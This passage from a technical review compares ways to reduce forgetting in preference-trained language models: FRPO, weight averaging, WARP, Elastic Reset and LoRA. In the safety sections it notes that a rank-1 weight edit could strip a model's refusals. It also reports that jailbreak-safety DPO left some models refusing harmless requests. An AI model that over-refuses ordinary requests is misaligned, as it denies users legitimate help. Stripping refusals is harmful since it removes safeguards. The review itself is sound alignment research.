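The worst Q follows from the same algebra as the optimum for the KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed. It gives each response a probability proportional to π(y) exp(−r(y)/λ), where λ is larger when the KL limit is tighter. For a fixed λ, the minimum becomes, up to a constant,

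−λ ln E_π[exp(−r(x, y)/λ)].

This expression gives low-reward responses extra weight. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, and another earns 1 on 80% of its responses and 0 on the rest. Their average rewards are equal, but at λ = 0.2 the expression equals 0.80 for the steady model and 0.32 for the erratic one. A change of 0.105 nats could double the erratic model's failures to 40% and cut its average reward to 0.6. Reweighting the steady model's responses would not lower its average reward.

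As λ grows, FRPO turns into ordinary GRPO. For small changes to the model, the best λ is about the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ), where ρ is how far fine-tuning moves the model. The researchers measured a standard deviation of about 0.07 in safety training, and most of their fine-tuning runs moved the model by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token. This gives a λ between 0.09 and 0.35, and they used 0.2. FRPO needs no extra sampling because it only changes how GRPO weights each group of responses.

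The researchers used FRPO to train Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, with a safety reward for the harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward for the harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K in the ordinary way. Both FRPO models kept higher refusal rates and gave less harmful answers than models trained with GRPO on the same data. The advantage was larger for Mistral, although its safety still declined.

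The FRPO models were safer, and not simply because they had learned less. Each cell gives the change in Mistral's score, in points, after training on GSM8K.

| Safety training | GSM8K | MMLU | Instruction following | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +7.1 | −0.8 | +3.6 | −7.9 |
| FRPO | +7.5 | −1.0 | +0.4 | −6.7 |

FRPO protected the rewarded behavior but not coding performance, which fell by about as much as it did with GRPO. Across 48 ways of fine-tuning Mistral on GSM8K or general instructions, the helpfulness reward collapsed once the model had moved more than about 0.3 nats per token, whichever method had trained it. Below that point, FRPO kept more of the safety reward.

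The method also helped preserve mathematical skill. A Qwen mathematics model scored 73.0% on a set of competition problems before it was fine-tuned on code. Its mathematics score then fell to 42.3% with GRPO but only to 64.5% with FRPO at λ = 2, and both versions scored about 62% on coding. When the later training was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, however, smaller values of λ kept the model safer but made it slightly less helpful.

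FRPO relies on later training staying within the KL limit, which the original developer cannot enforce once the weights are public. It can be combined with replay. The researchers had the trained models write new responses to 5% of the safety prompts and added these to the GSM8K data. FRPO with this replay kept more of the safety reward than GRPO did.

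## Averaging the weights from before and after preference training

The methods so far all change the training or its data. Weight averaging happens after training has finished. It combines the starting model's weights, θ₀, with the weights after preference fine-tuning, θ:

θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ.

For example, if training raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.70, averaging at α = 0.25 sets it to 0.55. An α of 0 gives the starting model, and an α of 1 gives the fully trained one. The result is a single model of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run than either original. Developers can try many values of α without training again.

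*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), one of the broadest direct comparisons of protective methods, found that averaging gave a better trade-off curve than almost all the other methods. Evidence from other kinds of training is more mixed, and averaging can weaken safety and other behavior that training added.

### Why averaging can work

Averaging two unrelated networks usually fails, even when both compute the same thing. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units, whose output is

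max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

This always equals x. Swapping the two hidden units changes the order of the weights but not the output. The units' input weights are (1, −1) before the swap and (−1, 1) after it. Their average is (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can usually be averaged directly, because each hidden unit keeps roughly the same role during fine-tuning. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), such models tend to lie in the same low-loss region, so the straight line between their weights avoids high-loss areas, a property called linear mode connectivity. If the models do not share an origin, developers first have to match up their hidden units.

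Connectivity explains why the averaged model works at all, and the shape of the loss helps explain why it can keep most of the alignment gain while undoing most of the damage to old abilities. Suppose the loss on old abilities is α² and the loss on preferences is (1 − α)².

| α | Damage to old abilities | Share of the preference gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
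| 0.8 | 64% | 96% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

In this example, stopping training early or penalizing distance from θ₀ would trace the same curve, because a single number describes how far the model has moved. Real models have billions of weights, and each method can reach different combinations of them, so only experiments can show which gives the best trade-off.

### The comparison with other methods

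Lin and colleagues used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model whose pretraining data is public. They trained it on ShareGPT conversations to get the starting model, then applied rejection sampling with human preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. In each of 10 rounds, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best response to each prompt, and the researchers trained the model on those.

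The researchers measured the abilities the model had before preference training with four multiple-choice tests that they group as common sense, two reading tests (SQuAD and DROP), and French-to-English translation. Reading and translation scores fell as the reward rose, while common sense scores improved at first and then declined.

The researchers traced a curve for each protective method by varying its settings.

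| Method | Settings |
|---|---|
| Early stopping | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
| L1 penalty, on the absolute change in each weight | Strengths from 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty, on the squared change in each weight | Strengths from 0.01 to 0.1 |
| LoRA | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation, which penalizes changes in the model's predictions | Strengths from 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| Weight averaging | α from 0 to 1 |

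Every method reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward. Lin and colleagues report that averaging the weights from before and after preference training had a better trade-off curve than nearly all the other methods. It also beat a moving average of the weights taken during training.

Part of this advantage may come from how the researchers trained the other methods. For the methods that alter training, they collected the best responses from a completed run and trained the starting model on that fixed set, whereas averaging used a model that had trained on responses it generated during training. As described earlier, training on a fixed set can cause more forgetting, even when the model wrote the responses itself.

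The alignment axis is also limited because it shows the average score from a reward model, not human judgments. A higher score could come from better responses or from responses that merely exploit the reward model.

In a separate experiment with PPO, the researchers compared averaging with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off. They left out weaker penalties because PPO became unstable below 0.05 and collapsed before reaching its highest reward. This is a weaker test of the KL penalty than the number of published comparisons with PPO might suggest, because it covers only three settings and uses an unstable algorithm.

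### Averaging against pretraining replay

The researchers also tried replay, which mixes pretraining text into the preference stage. They had 400 million tokens of alignment data and added between 100 million and 1.6 billion tokens of pretraining text. Replay did better than weight averaging on reading but worse on common sense and translation.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text covered too little of the pretraining data, which had 1.2 trillion tokens. Even the largest sample, 1.6 billion tokens, was only about 0.13% of the total. (The paper gives the share as 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another, but its token counts imply 0.13%.)

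Averaging does not depend on a sample in this way, because θ₀ contains what the model learned from the full dataset. It also requires no access to that dataset. But the result on reading matches the InstructGPT experiments, in which pretraining text restored much of the lost reading performance. Replay may work better for a developer who knows which skill is at risk and has text that exercises it.

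### A theory based on different features

To explain why averaging works, Lin and colleagues analyse a simple classifier that recognizes each class from several features, such as a dog's shape and fur. Each feature fails with probability p, and a model that uses more features is less likely to be wrong.

Suppose two models for the same task use n features each and have m of them in common. The formula in the paper implies that the averaged model is as accurate as a single model with

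2n² / (n + m)

features. With n = 20, this is 40 if the models share no features, about 27 if they share 10, and 20 if they share all of them. Averaging therefore helps most when the models have learned different ways to do the same thing. If the two tasks have no classes in common, averaging improves neither.

The theory fits preference training only loosely. The trained model started from θ₀, so the two probably share most of their features, and the theory predicts the smallest benefit in that case. It also predicts that averaging models for unrelated tasks causes no loss, whereas in practice averaging usually lowers the reward somewhat.

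Averaging the weights should help more in a transformer's early layers than in its later ones. The early layers tend to represent basic properties of words, which are useful for both translation and helpful answers, while the later layers are probably more specific to the task.

To check this, the researchers divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the other two fully trained. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the old abilities. They found the same pattern in models trained with DPO and PPO.

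### Choosing a ratio for each block of layers

Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA) uses this finding by giving each block its own ratio. The developer fixes the average ratio, such as 0.3, and an optimizer searches for the block ratios that give the highest reward at that average, perhaps 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

Lin and colleagues collected about 2,000 high-reward responses from the trained model and chose the averaging ratios that made those responses most probable. Searching directly for the ratios that give the highest reward would require more reinforcement learning. Their method needs only preference data, so the developer does not have to list every ability that averaging should protect.

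HMA improved on ordinary averaging with all three training algorithms. Three blocks worked better than six or nine. With more blocks, the reward rose but reading scores fell, probably because the search overfitted the preference data. AdaMerging, an earlier method that learns a ratio for each layer, had a similar problem. When the researchers tuned it on labelled reading examples, it did poorly on common sense.

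They then applied HMA to two released 7-billion-parameter chat models, Zephyr-7B-β (a version of Mistral 7B trained with DPO) and Zephyr-7B-Gemma (based on a Google model). For the win rates, GPT-4 judged the models' responses against its own.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With HMA | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
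| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With HMA | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score improved, though some only slightly, and the results have no error bars. The comparison also omits the starting models' scores, so it does not show how much of the original loss HMA recovered.

### Which model the recommended ratio favors

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they report reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. They used it for the Zephyr results. By their formula, this mixes 80% of the starting model with 20% of the trained model. A fifth of the update is unlikely to keep the whole alignment gain. In the quadratic example above, it would keep 36%.

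The result may be real. Most of the useful change may come early on the path from θ₀ to θ, with the rest of the update mainly exploiting the reward model. Alternatively, the experiments may have used α for the starting model's share, which would make the recommended mixture 80% trained model.

There is weak evidence that α is reversed, meaning that it is the starting model's share of the mixture. The main HMA experiments covered values from 0.1 to 0.6. If α is the starting model's share, these mixtures range from mostly the trained model to roughly even, which is where a developer would normally look. Otherwise, the experiments left out every mixture close to the fully trained model. However, every written definition in the paper makes α the trained model's share.

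The paper is unclear on this point, and the two readings produce very different models. Developers should therefore test a range of ratios instead of copying 0.2, especially since each additional ratio requires only another evaluation.

### Calibration and variety

Preference training can also make a model overconfident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measures this with expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but right only 40% of the time has an ECE of 0.5.

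These experiments averaged the weights of pretrained models with those of the instruct models that developers had built from them, so the results reflect all of post-training, including instruction training, not just the preference stage.

Post-training made calibration worse in every model tested. For Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.024 to 0.533, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, instruct models had an average confidence of over 90%, compared with about 40% for pretrained models.

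These are the results for mixtures of the two Gemma-3-12B models. Here α is the instruct model's share, and IFEval tests instruction following.

| α | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| 0.2 | 43.9 | 0.125 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 48.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
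| 1 | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model was more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and had half the instruct model's calibration error. Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a simple default based on results like this. But the same mixture lost 30 points on IFEval and 13 on hard mathematics, which makes it a poor choice for an assistant. At α = 0.9, the model kept nearly all of its instruction following and mathematics and improved slightly in accuracy and calibration.

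Other models paid more for the same ratio. Each cell below gives the instruct model's score, then the score at α = 0.9.

| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.8 / 28.5 | 0.642 / 0.527 | 70.4 / 60.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 47.8 / 49.8 | 0.478 / 0.341 | 80.6 / 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1 / 45.0 | 0.451 / 0.277 | 71.4 / 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7 / 37.7 | 0.191 / 0.064 | 73.0 / 39.2 |

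Llama's IFEval score fell by 34 points at α = 0.9 but only another 7 at α = 0.8. The abrupt first drop could be partly an artifact of testing, a possibility Hu and colleagues do not examine. For example, the merged models might not have received prompts in the chat format used to train the instruct model.

They conclude that averaging helps larger models more, but this holds for the Gemma family and not for Qwen. The best Gemma mixture beat the instruct model on MMLU-Pro by over 4 points at 12 and 27 billion parameters and by less at smaller sizes. Qwen's largest gain was about 5 points at 3 billion parameters, compared with under 3 at 7 billion.

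Averaging also made responses more varied. On NoveltyBench, which asks open-ended questions and counts distinct ideas, some mixtures of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma models were both useful and diverse. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in human populations, the best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the pretrained model and 18.2 for the instruct model.

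Temperature scaling is a simpler way to correct overconfidence. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which lowers confidence without changing which answer ranks first. It therefore avoids the loss of instruction following, but Hu and colleagues point out that it needs labelled examples for each task and cannot improve accuracy. It may be the better choice when overconfidence is the only problem.

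Hu and colleagues found no benefit from values of α above 1, which extrapolate past the trained model by exaggerating the change that post-training made. At α = 2, Gemma-3-12B scored 10.4% on IFEval and 0.6% on hard mathematics. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* cites another study in which extrapolation improved performance, so the result may depend on how far the original training had gone.

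### Cases where averaging did not reduce forgetting

Harmon and colleagues, however, found that averaging models from before and after specialized training did not reliably reduce forgetting, and in one case it ruined the model.

Their clearest results come from averaging Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with two reasoning models built from it, OpenThinker and OpenThinker3. The table gives each model's MMLU accuracy, corrected for guessing. The ranges reflect small differences between the comparisons.

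| Reasoning model | Instruct alone | 80% instruct | 20% instruct | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker | 66.1% | 67.3% | 62.6% | 60.0% |
| OpenThinker3 | 63.8–67.8% | 31.7% | 24.9% | 63.8–66.7% |

A weighted average of OpenThinker and the instruct model, with 80% of the weight on the instruct model, did slightly better overall than either model alone. It scored 70.1% on the mathematics questions, close to OpenThinker's 72.1% and above the instruct model's 65.3%. With only 20% of the weight on the instruct model, the mathematics score fell to 63.1%, worse than both original models.

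Both OpenThinker3 mixtures collapsed, often repeating words or phrases, typically without giving a final answer. The two parent models had similar scores, so the problem came from mixing their weights. This is consistent with a failure of linear mode connectivity, even though the models shared an origin.

Harmon and colleagues also report that merging Qwen2.5 with its coding version caused moderate forgetting. This result is hard to interpret because the tables seem to be mislabeled. The maximum possible losses listed for the "base" and "coder" models almost exactly match the figures given elsewhere in the paper for the coder and its instruct version, so it is unclear which models the researchers compared.

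### Why the findings differ

Harmon and colleagues suggest that merging may have failed because they merged only two models, while earlier work often merged eight or more. This cannot be the main reason, since Lin and colleagues and Hu and colleagues also merged two at a time and found benefits.

Their other suggestion, that the weights had moved too far apart, is more plausible. Preference training usually makes a small change to a model that can already hold a conversation. Heavy reasoning training teaches a model to write long solutions in a new format, and may move the weights out of the region where averaging works. Yet post-training also changes a pretrained model a great deal, and Hu and colleagues' mixtures did not collapse. So neither the amount of training nor a shared origin is enough to predict whether averaging will work.

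The type of test probably matters too. Measuring calibration on multiple-choice questions requires only the probability of each option. Harmon and colleagues made the models write out their reasoning, so a model that started repeating itself would fail even if it still ranked the right option first. Hu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their mixtures did much better on multiple-choice knowledge questions than on IFEval and mathematics, which require written answers.

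Average scores can also hide losses on individual questions. Compared with the instruct model, the better OpenThinker mixture forgot 3.6% of questions even though its average rose. The averages in the other two studies could hide similar losses.

Lin and colleagues' experiments are the closest to ordinary preference fine-tuning, so averaging is reasonable to try there. A developer can quickly check for the OpenThinker3 problem by having an evenly mixed model write some long answers. If the answers are incoherent, the developer should use another method or keep α very close to 0 or 1.

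### Averaging during training

Developers can also average weights while training is still under way. The usual tool is an exponential moving average, which updates a second copy of the weights after each step:

θ_ema ← μ θ_ema + (1 − μ)θ.

With μ = 0.99, each update keeps 99% of the old average and adds 1% of the current model. *EMAgnet* (2026), a paper about training agents to play games, cites earlier work in which such averages improved generalization, robustness and calibration. It also cites studies, including some on reinforcement learning from human feedback, that used such an average as the reference model for regularization.

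A moving reference protects old abilities less strictly than a fixed one. If the policy moves one unit per step in a constant direction and μ = 0.99, the moving average settles about 99 units behind it. After 1,000 steps the policy is 1,000 units from the starting model, but a penalty based on the moving average is computed from a gap of only about 99 units. The penalty therefore limits how quickly the model changes more than how much it changes in total.

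WARP deals with this by adding a step that pulls the model back. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, use averaging in three places:

1. During reinforcement learning, the reference model for the KL penalty is a moving average of the policy.
2. After several separate training runs, spherical interpolation combines the resulting policies into one.
3. Ordinary linear averaging then mixes the combined policy with the initial model, to recover what the model learned in pretraining.

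The result becomes the initial model for another cycle.

Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, follows a curved path between two sets of weights. *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* (2024) describes a version that works on each model's change from a common base model. If one run changes two weights by (3, 0) and another by (0, 3), their linear average is (1.5, 1.5), with a length of only 2.1. SLERP gives (2.1, 2.1), which keeps the original length of 3. Averaging the result with the base model then halves the change to about (1.1, 1.1).

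The choice between SLERP and linear averaging matters less when the two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction. Hu and colleagues used SLERP for their main results, but linear averaging gave almost identical scores. For the even mixture of the Gemma-3-12B models, MMLU-Pro accuracy was 44.07% with SLERP and 44.04% with linear averaging.

Averaging separate runs may also cancel some of their random differences. *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages models trained on different rewards, suggests that this reduction in variance is partly why averaging sometimes beats training one model on the combined rewards.

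In experiments with Google's Gemma models, WARP achieved higher rewards at the same KL divergence from the initial model. This does not directly show that the model kept more of its old abilities, because KL measured on the training prompts can miss declines on other tasks. WARP also takes far more compute than a single averaging step, since every cycle needs several reinforcement learning runs.

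Elastic Reset is an alternative that uses less compute because it needs only one run. At regular intervals during training, it replaces the current model with a moving average of its weights, then resets the moving average to the starting model.

In the constant-speed example, suppose a reset happens every 100 steps. The first reset moves the model from 100 units away from its starting point to 37. The next two leave it 61 and 76 units away, and the distance after each later reset levels off at about 102. Without resets, the model would be 300 units away after three intervals and still moving away. Models don't move at a constant speed in real training, but the example shows how repeated resets can limit drift without a KL penalty.

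Elastic Reset was tested on a small translation benchmark, a task that rewarded positive film reviews, and a technical question-answering chatbot based on LLaMA-7B. Models trained with it recovered quickly after each reset and reached a higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. However, when Lin and colleagues tried a moving-average method based on this work, it did worse than averaging the models from before and after training.

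### What averaging does to safety

If preference training taught a model to refuse harmful requests, averaging its weights with the starting model's may weaken those refusals. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested refusals directly. Lin and colleagues' reward model combined helpfulness and harmlessness into one score, which could stay high while refusals declined.

Hu and colleagues did run two related tests. ToxiGen concerns toxic statements about groups of people, and a higher score means a safer model. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so a lower score is safer.

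| α | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Giving the pretrained model a 10% share of the average lowered the ToxiGen score by 28 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. At the same ratio, Gemma kept almost all of its instruction following, so a developer who checked only IFEval would have missed the drop in its ToxiGen score.

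The size of the ToxiGen drop is uncertain. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 at every ratio from 0 to 0.3, so those models may have been giving the same answer to every question. The sudden fall between α = 1 and α = 0.9, like Llama's on IFEval, could also be partly due to the prompt format.

Hu and colleagues argue that a merged model is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which is already public. Their results do not fully support this, since several Qwen mixtures scored worse than the pretrained model on both tests, though only by about 2 points. More generally, a pretrained model often fails to follow harmful requests because it follows all requests poorly. A mixture could therefore be less safe than the pretrained model if it gained the ability to follow instructions without the refusals that normally come with it.

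Averaging probably weakens refusals less when the model learned them more strongly, so two models that both refuse most harmful requests could respond quite differently to it. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the log-odds of refusing change in proportion to α. If training raises them from −2 to 2, the refusal rate goes from 12% to 88%, but averaging lowers it to 77% at α = 0.8 and 50% at α = 0.5. If training raises them from −2 to 6, the rate is still 99% at α = 0.8 and 88% at α = 0.5.

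Averaging can also improve safety when the starting model was safer than the preference-trained one. Ivison and colleagues found that DPO on Chatbot Arena data sharply lowered a model's safety score. Averaging that model's weights with those of its starting model would probably restore some of the loss, though they did not try it. Developers should measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests at each ratio they consider, because a ratio that works well for reading or calibration may work poorly for safety.

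## Low-rank adaptation and penalties on weight change

Averaging undoes part of a weight change after training, but developers can also restrict the change during training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the form the change can take, while a weight penalty increases the training loss as the change gets larger.

### The low-rank update

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then uses

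W + BA.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is initially unchanged. Most software also multiplies BA by a fixed scale.

Each unit of rank adds one direction to the layer's output, in proportion to how far the input points along one input direction. A rank-16 update can therefore change the layer's response to at most 16 independent input directions, while full training can change its response to all 4,096.

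A low-rank update can still change a model's behavior a great deal. Suppose a model represents "this request is harmful" along a single direction u, and later layers refuse when that signal is strong. Replacing a layer's weights W with W − u(uᵀW) removes the signal from that layer's output. LoRA could represent this rank-1 update with 8,192 numbers, yet the change might stop the model from refusing anything. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost ability on some tasks after DPO with LoRA, even though only 0.034% of the weights were trained.

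### LoRA in code and mathematics training

In the best-known comparison of LoRA with full training, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics. They used continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens or instruction training on question-and-answer pairs, but no preference training. They measured learning with HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics, and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

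Each cell below gives the LoRA score, then the score for full training. The two scores for a method can come from different points in its training.

| Training | LoRA rank | New skill | Old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 256 | 0.224 / 0.263 | 0.617 / 0.545 |
| Code, instruction training | 64 | 0.417 / 0.497 | 0.509 / 0.414 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 256 | 0.203 / 0.293 | 0.616 / 0.613 |
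| Mathematics, instruction training | 256 | 0.634 / 0.642 | 0.567 / 0.559 |

In code training, LoRA kept much more of the model's old abilities than full fine-tuning did, but it also learned less. In mathematics, the two methods forgot similar amounts, and full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Raising the rank made LoRA learn more and forget more, so it works like weakening a penalty on weight change.

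LoRA's strongest result is in code instruction training at rank 256, where it matched full training's HumanEval score (0.498 against 0.497) and forgot less. It also forgot less than full training with either dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, or weight decay. But weight decay pulls weights towards zero rather than their starting values, so this result does not show that LoRA works better than a penalty on weight change.

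### How much depends on the learning rate

Biderman and colleagues tuned each method's learning rate to maximize learning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that this choice produced much of LoRA's advantage. It reproduces their pattern with rates tuned this way. When the rate varies, full training at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less, and some fully trained model beats LoRA on both measures. The comparison used the pretraining optimizer, and its trade-off curves for GPT-2, a small and old model, generally favor full training.

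LoRA's learning rate matters too. Biderman and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods that train few weights, including LoRA, which had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the exceptions, with a small adapter on a Qwen model, the selected learning rate was unusually high and LoRA had the most forgetting.

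These results suggest treating LoRA as one way of limiting an update and comparing it with the obvious baseline, a lower learning rate. A developer who finds that LoRA forgets less than full training should lower the full-training rate until both methods learn equally well, and then compare forgetting again.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found a structural reason why LoRA sometimes forgets more. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components that each have an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the original components slightly. LoRA added strong new components, called intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the original ones.

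In RoBERTa, a small language model trained to classify sentences at several learning rates, forgetting and the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97. Accuracy on the new task was unrelated to the number of intruder dimensions. At high learning rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning did. The correlation between forgetting and intruder dimensions was weaker in Llama-2-7B, at 0.59.

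To test whether the intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a Llama model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these components to 30% of their strength cut forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original components of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the intruders cause forgetting, and it suggests that weakening them could repair a model without further training.

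Intruder dimensions also accumulate when LoRA is applied to one task after another. The researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. At every rank tested, performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and it fell fastest at the lowest ranks.

The same thing could happen in a pipeline that merges an instruction adapter (a trained pair of B and A matrices for each adapted layer) and then trains a new one on preferences. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* avoided a second adapter by continuing to train the instruction adapter with DPO. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping the adapters for different tasks separate, but that does not help when one assistant needs both sets of behavior at once.

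### LoRA in reinforcement learning

LoRA learns less than full training in some supervised settings, but this does not seem to carry over to reinforcement learning. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama and Qwen models with rewards for correct mathematics answers, and reports that LoRA matched the performance of full training even at rank 1.

The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning supplies little information. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each produces 320,000 right-or-wrong results, or at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights. Supervised training provides information with every token, so a large dataset can contain more information than a small adapter can store.

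Other papers report similar results. *SRPO* (2026) reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full training's score on a mathematics competition. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that LoRA is surprisingly competitive for alignment by reinforcement learning.

These findings make LoRA a practical choice, but they weaken one argument that it protects old abilities. If a model can learn as much from a rank-1 update as from full training, the update's small size does not limit how much the model's behavior changes. The Thinking Machines Lab experiments measured learning but not forgetting, so they do not show whether LoRA and full training cause different side effects when the model learns equally well with either.

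In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation...*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) tested for one such side effect, a change in factual precision. They trained LLaMA 7B with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using PPO and a reward model built from human preferences. They applied LoRA at rank 8 to the attention layers only, so they trained about 0.2% of the weights. Language models judged the responses against those of an older OpenAI model. The researchers measured factual precision by asking for short biographies and checking what share of the stated facts were true.

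| Model | Win rate | Factual precision | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.0% | 39.7% | 19.3 |
| Full PPO with KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 37.1 |
| LoRA PPO with KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 26.7 |
| LoRA PPO without KL penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 33.9 |

LoRA achieved the same gain in preference as full training but lost much less precision. Length could explain part of the difference, since the fully trained model wrote longer biographies and may have added facts it was less certain of, although LoRA without a KL penalty wrote nearly as much. Multiplying the last two columns gives roughly 13 true facts per biography for both models, with about 21 false ones for LoRA and 24 for full training.

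Removing the KL penalty did not reduce the win rate, so the researchers suggested that LoRA itself acts as a regularizer. They lacked the resources to test this by fully training a model without the penalty. The fully trained model in their comparison was an existing release with a shorter training run, so the comparison is not exact. Without the penalty, LoRA did not keep the model's outputs close to the original's, and by step 180 the KL divergence was six times as high as with the standard penalty. LoRA may make the penalty unnecessary for a good win rate, but it does not remove the need to measure drift.

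### LoRA under DPO

The most direct evidence on preference training comes from Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They used DPO to make three instruct models more resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The preference data paired safe and harmful responses to 4,000 jailbreak prompts. Some full-training runs added 12,000 pairs about general helpfulness.

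Each cell gives the percentage of jailbreak attempts that succeeded on one test (lower is better), then the scores on MMLU and a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 70.4 / 71.2 | 18.3 / 54.5 / 45.8 | 56.7 / 56.8 / 10.0 |
| Full, safety pairs only | 16.0 / 70.0 / 66.4 | 6.5 / 11.8 / 45.8 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.6 |
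| Full, with general pairs | 30.0 / 70.5 / 69.2 | 21.2 / 55.0 / 47.4 | 37.2 / 53.0 / 11.4 |
| LoRA, safety pairs only | 29.4 / 70.2 / 71.6 | 11.2 / 54.4 / 46.2 | 40.0 / 55.1 / 11.8 |

LoRA preserved nearly all the measured abilities but gained less safety than full training on the same pairs. Its results were closer to those of full training on a mixture of those pairs and general data. For Llama, LoRA was safer than the mixture on all three jailbreak tests. For Qwen and Mistral, the mixture was clearly safer on two of the three. LoRA therefore had roughly the same effect as adding 12,000 general pairs, which makes it useful to a developer who lacks good general data.

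The collapses on MMLU probably do not reflect lost knowledge. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so a model that scores 0.2% must be failing to answer. Mou and colleagues looked at the responses and found that the fully trained models often refused harmless requests.

LoRA did better when the researchers trained models to imitate safe refusals instead of using DPO. With LoRA, Llama's jailbreak rate fell to 0.5% and its MMLU score was 53.5, compared with 0.1% and 9.3 with full training. Here LoRA kept almost the entire safety gain, so learning less cannot explain why it preserved so much more ability. This was supervised training, and the researchers did not test reinforcement learning.

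### Why larger weight changes did less damage

In the models Mou and colleagues examined, LoRA changed the weights more than full training did in most layers, but it harmed general abilities less. This agrees with the finding in *RL's Razor* that the size of the weight change predicts forgetting poorly.

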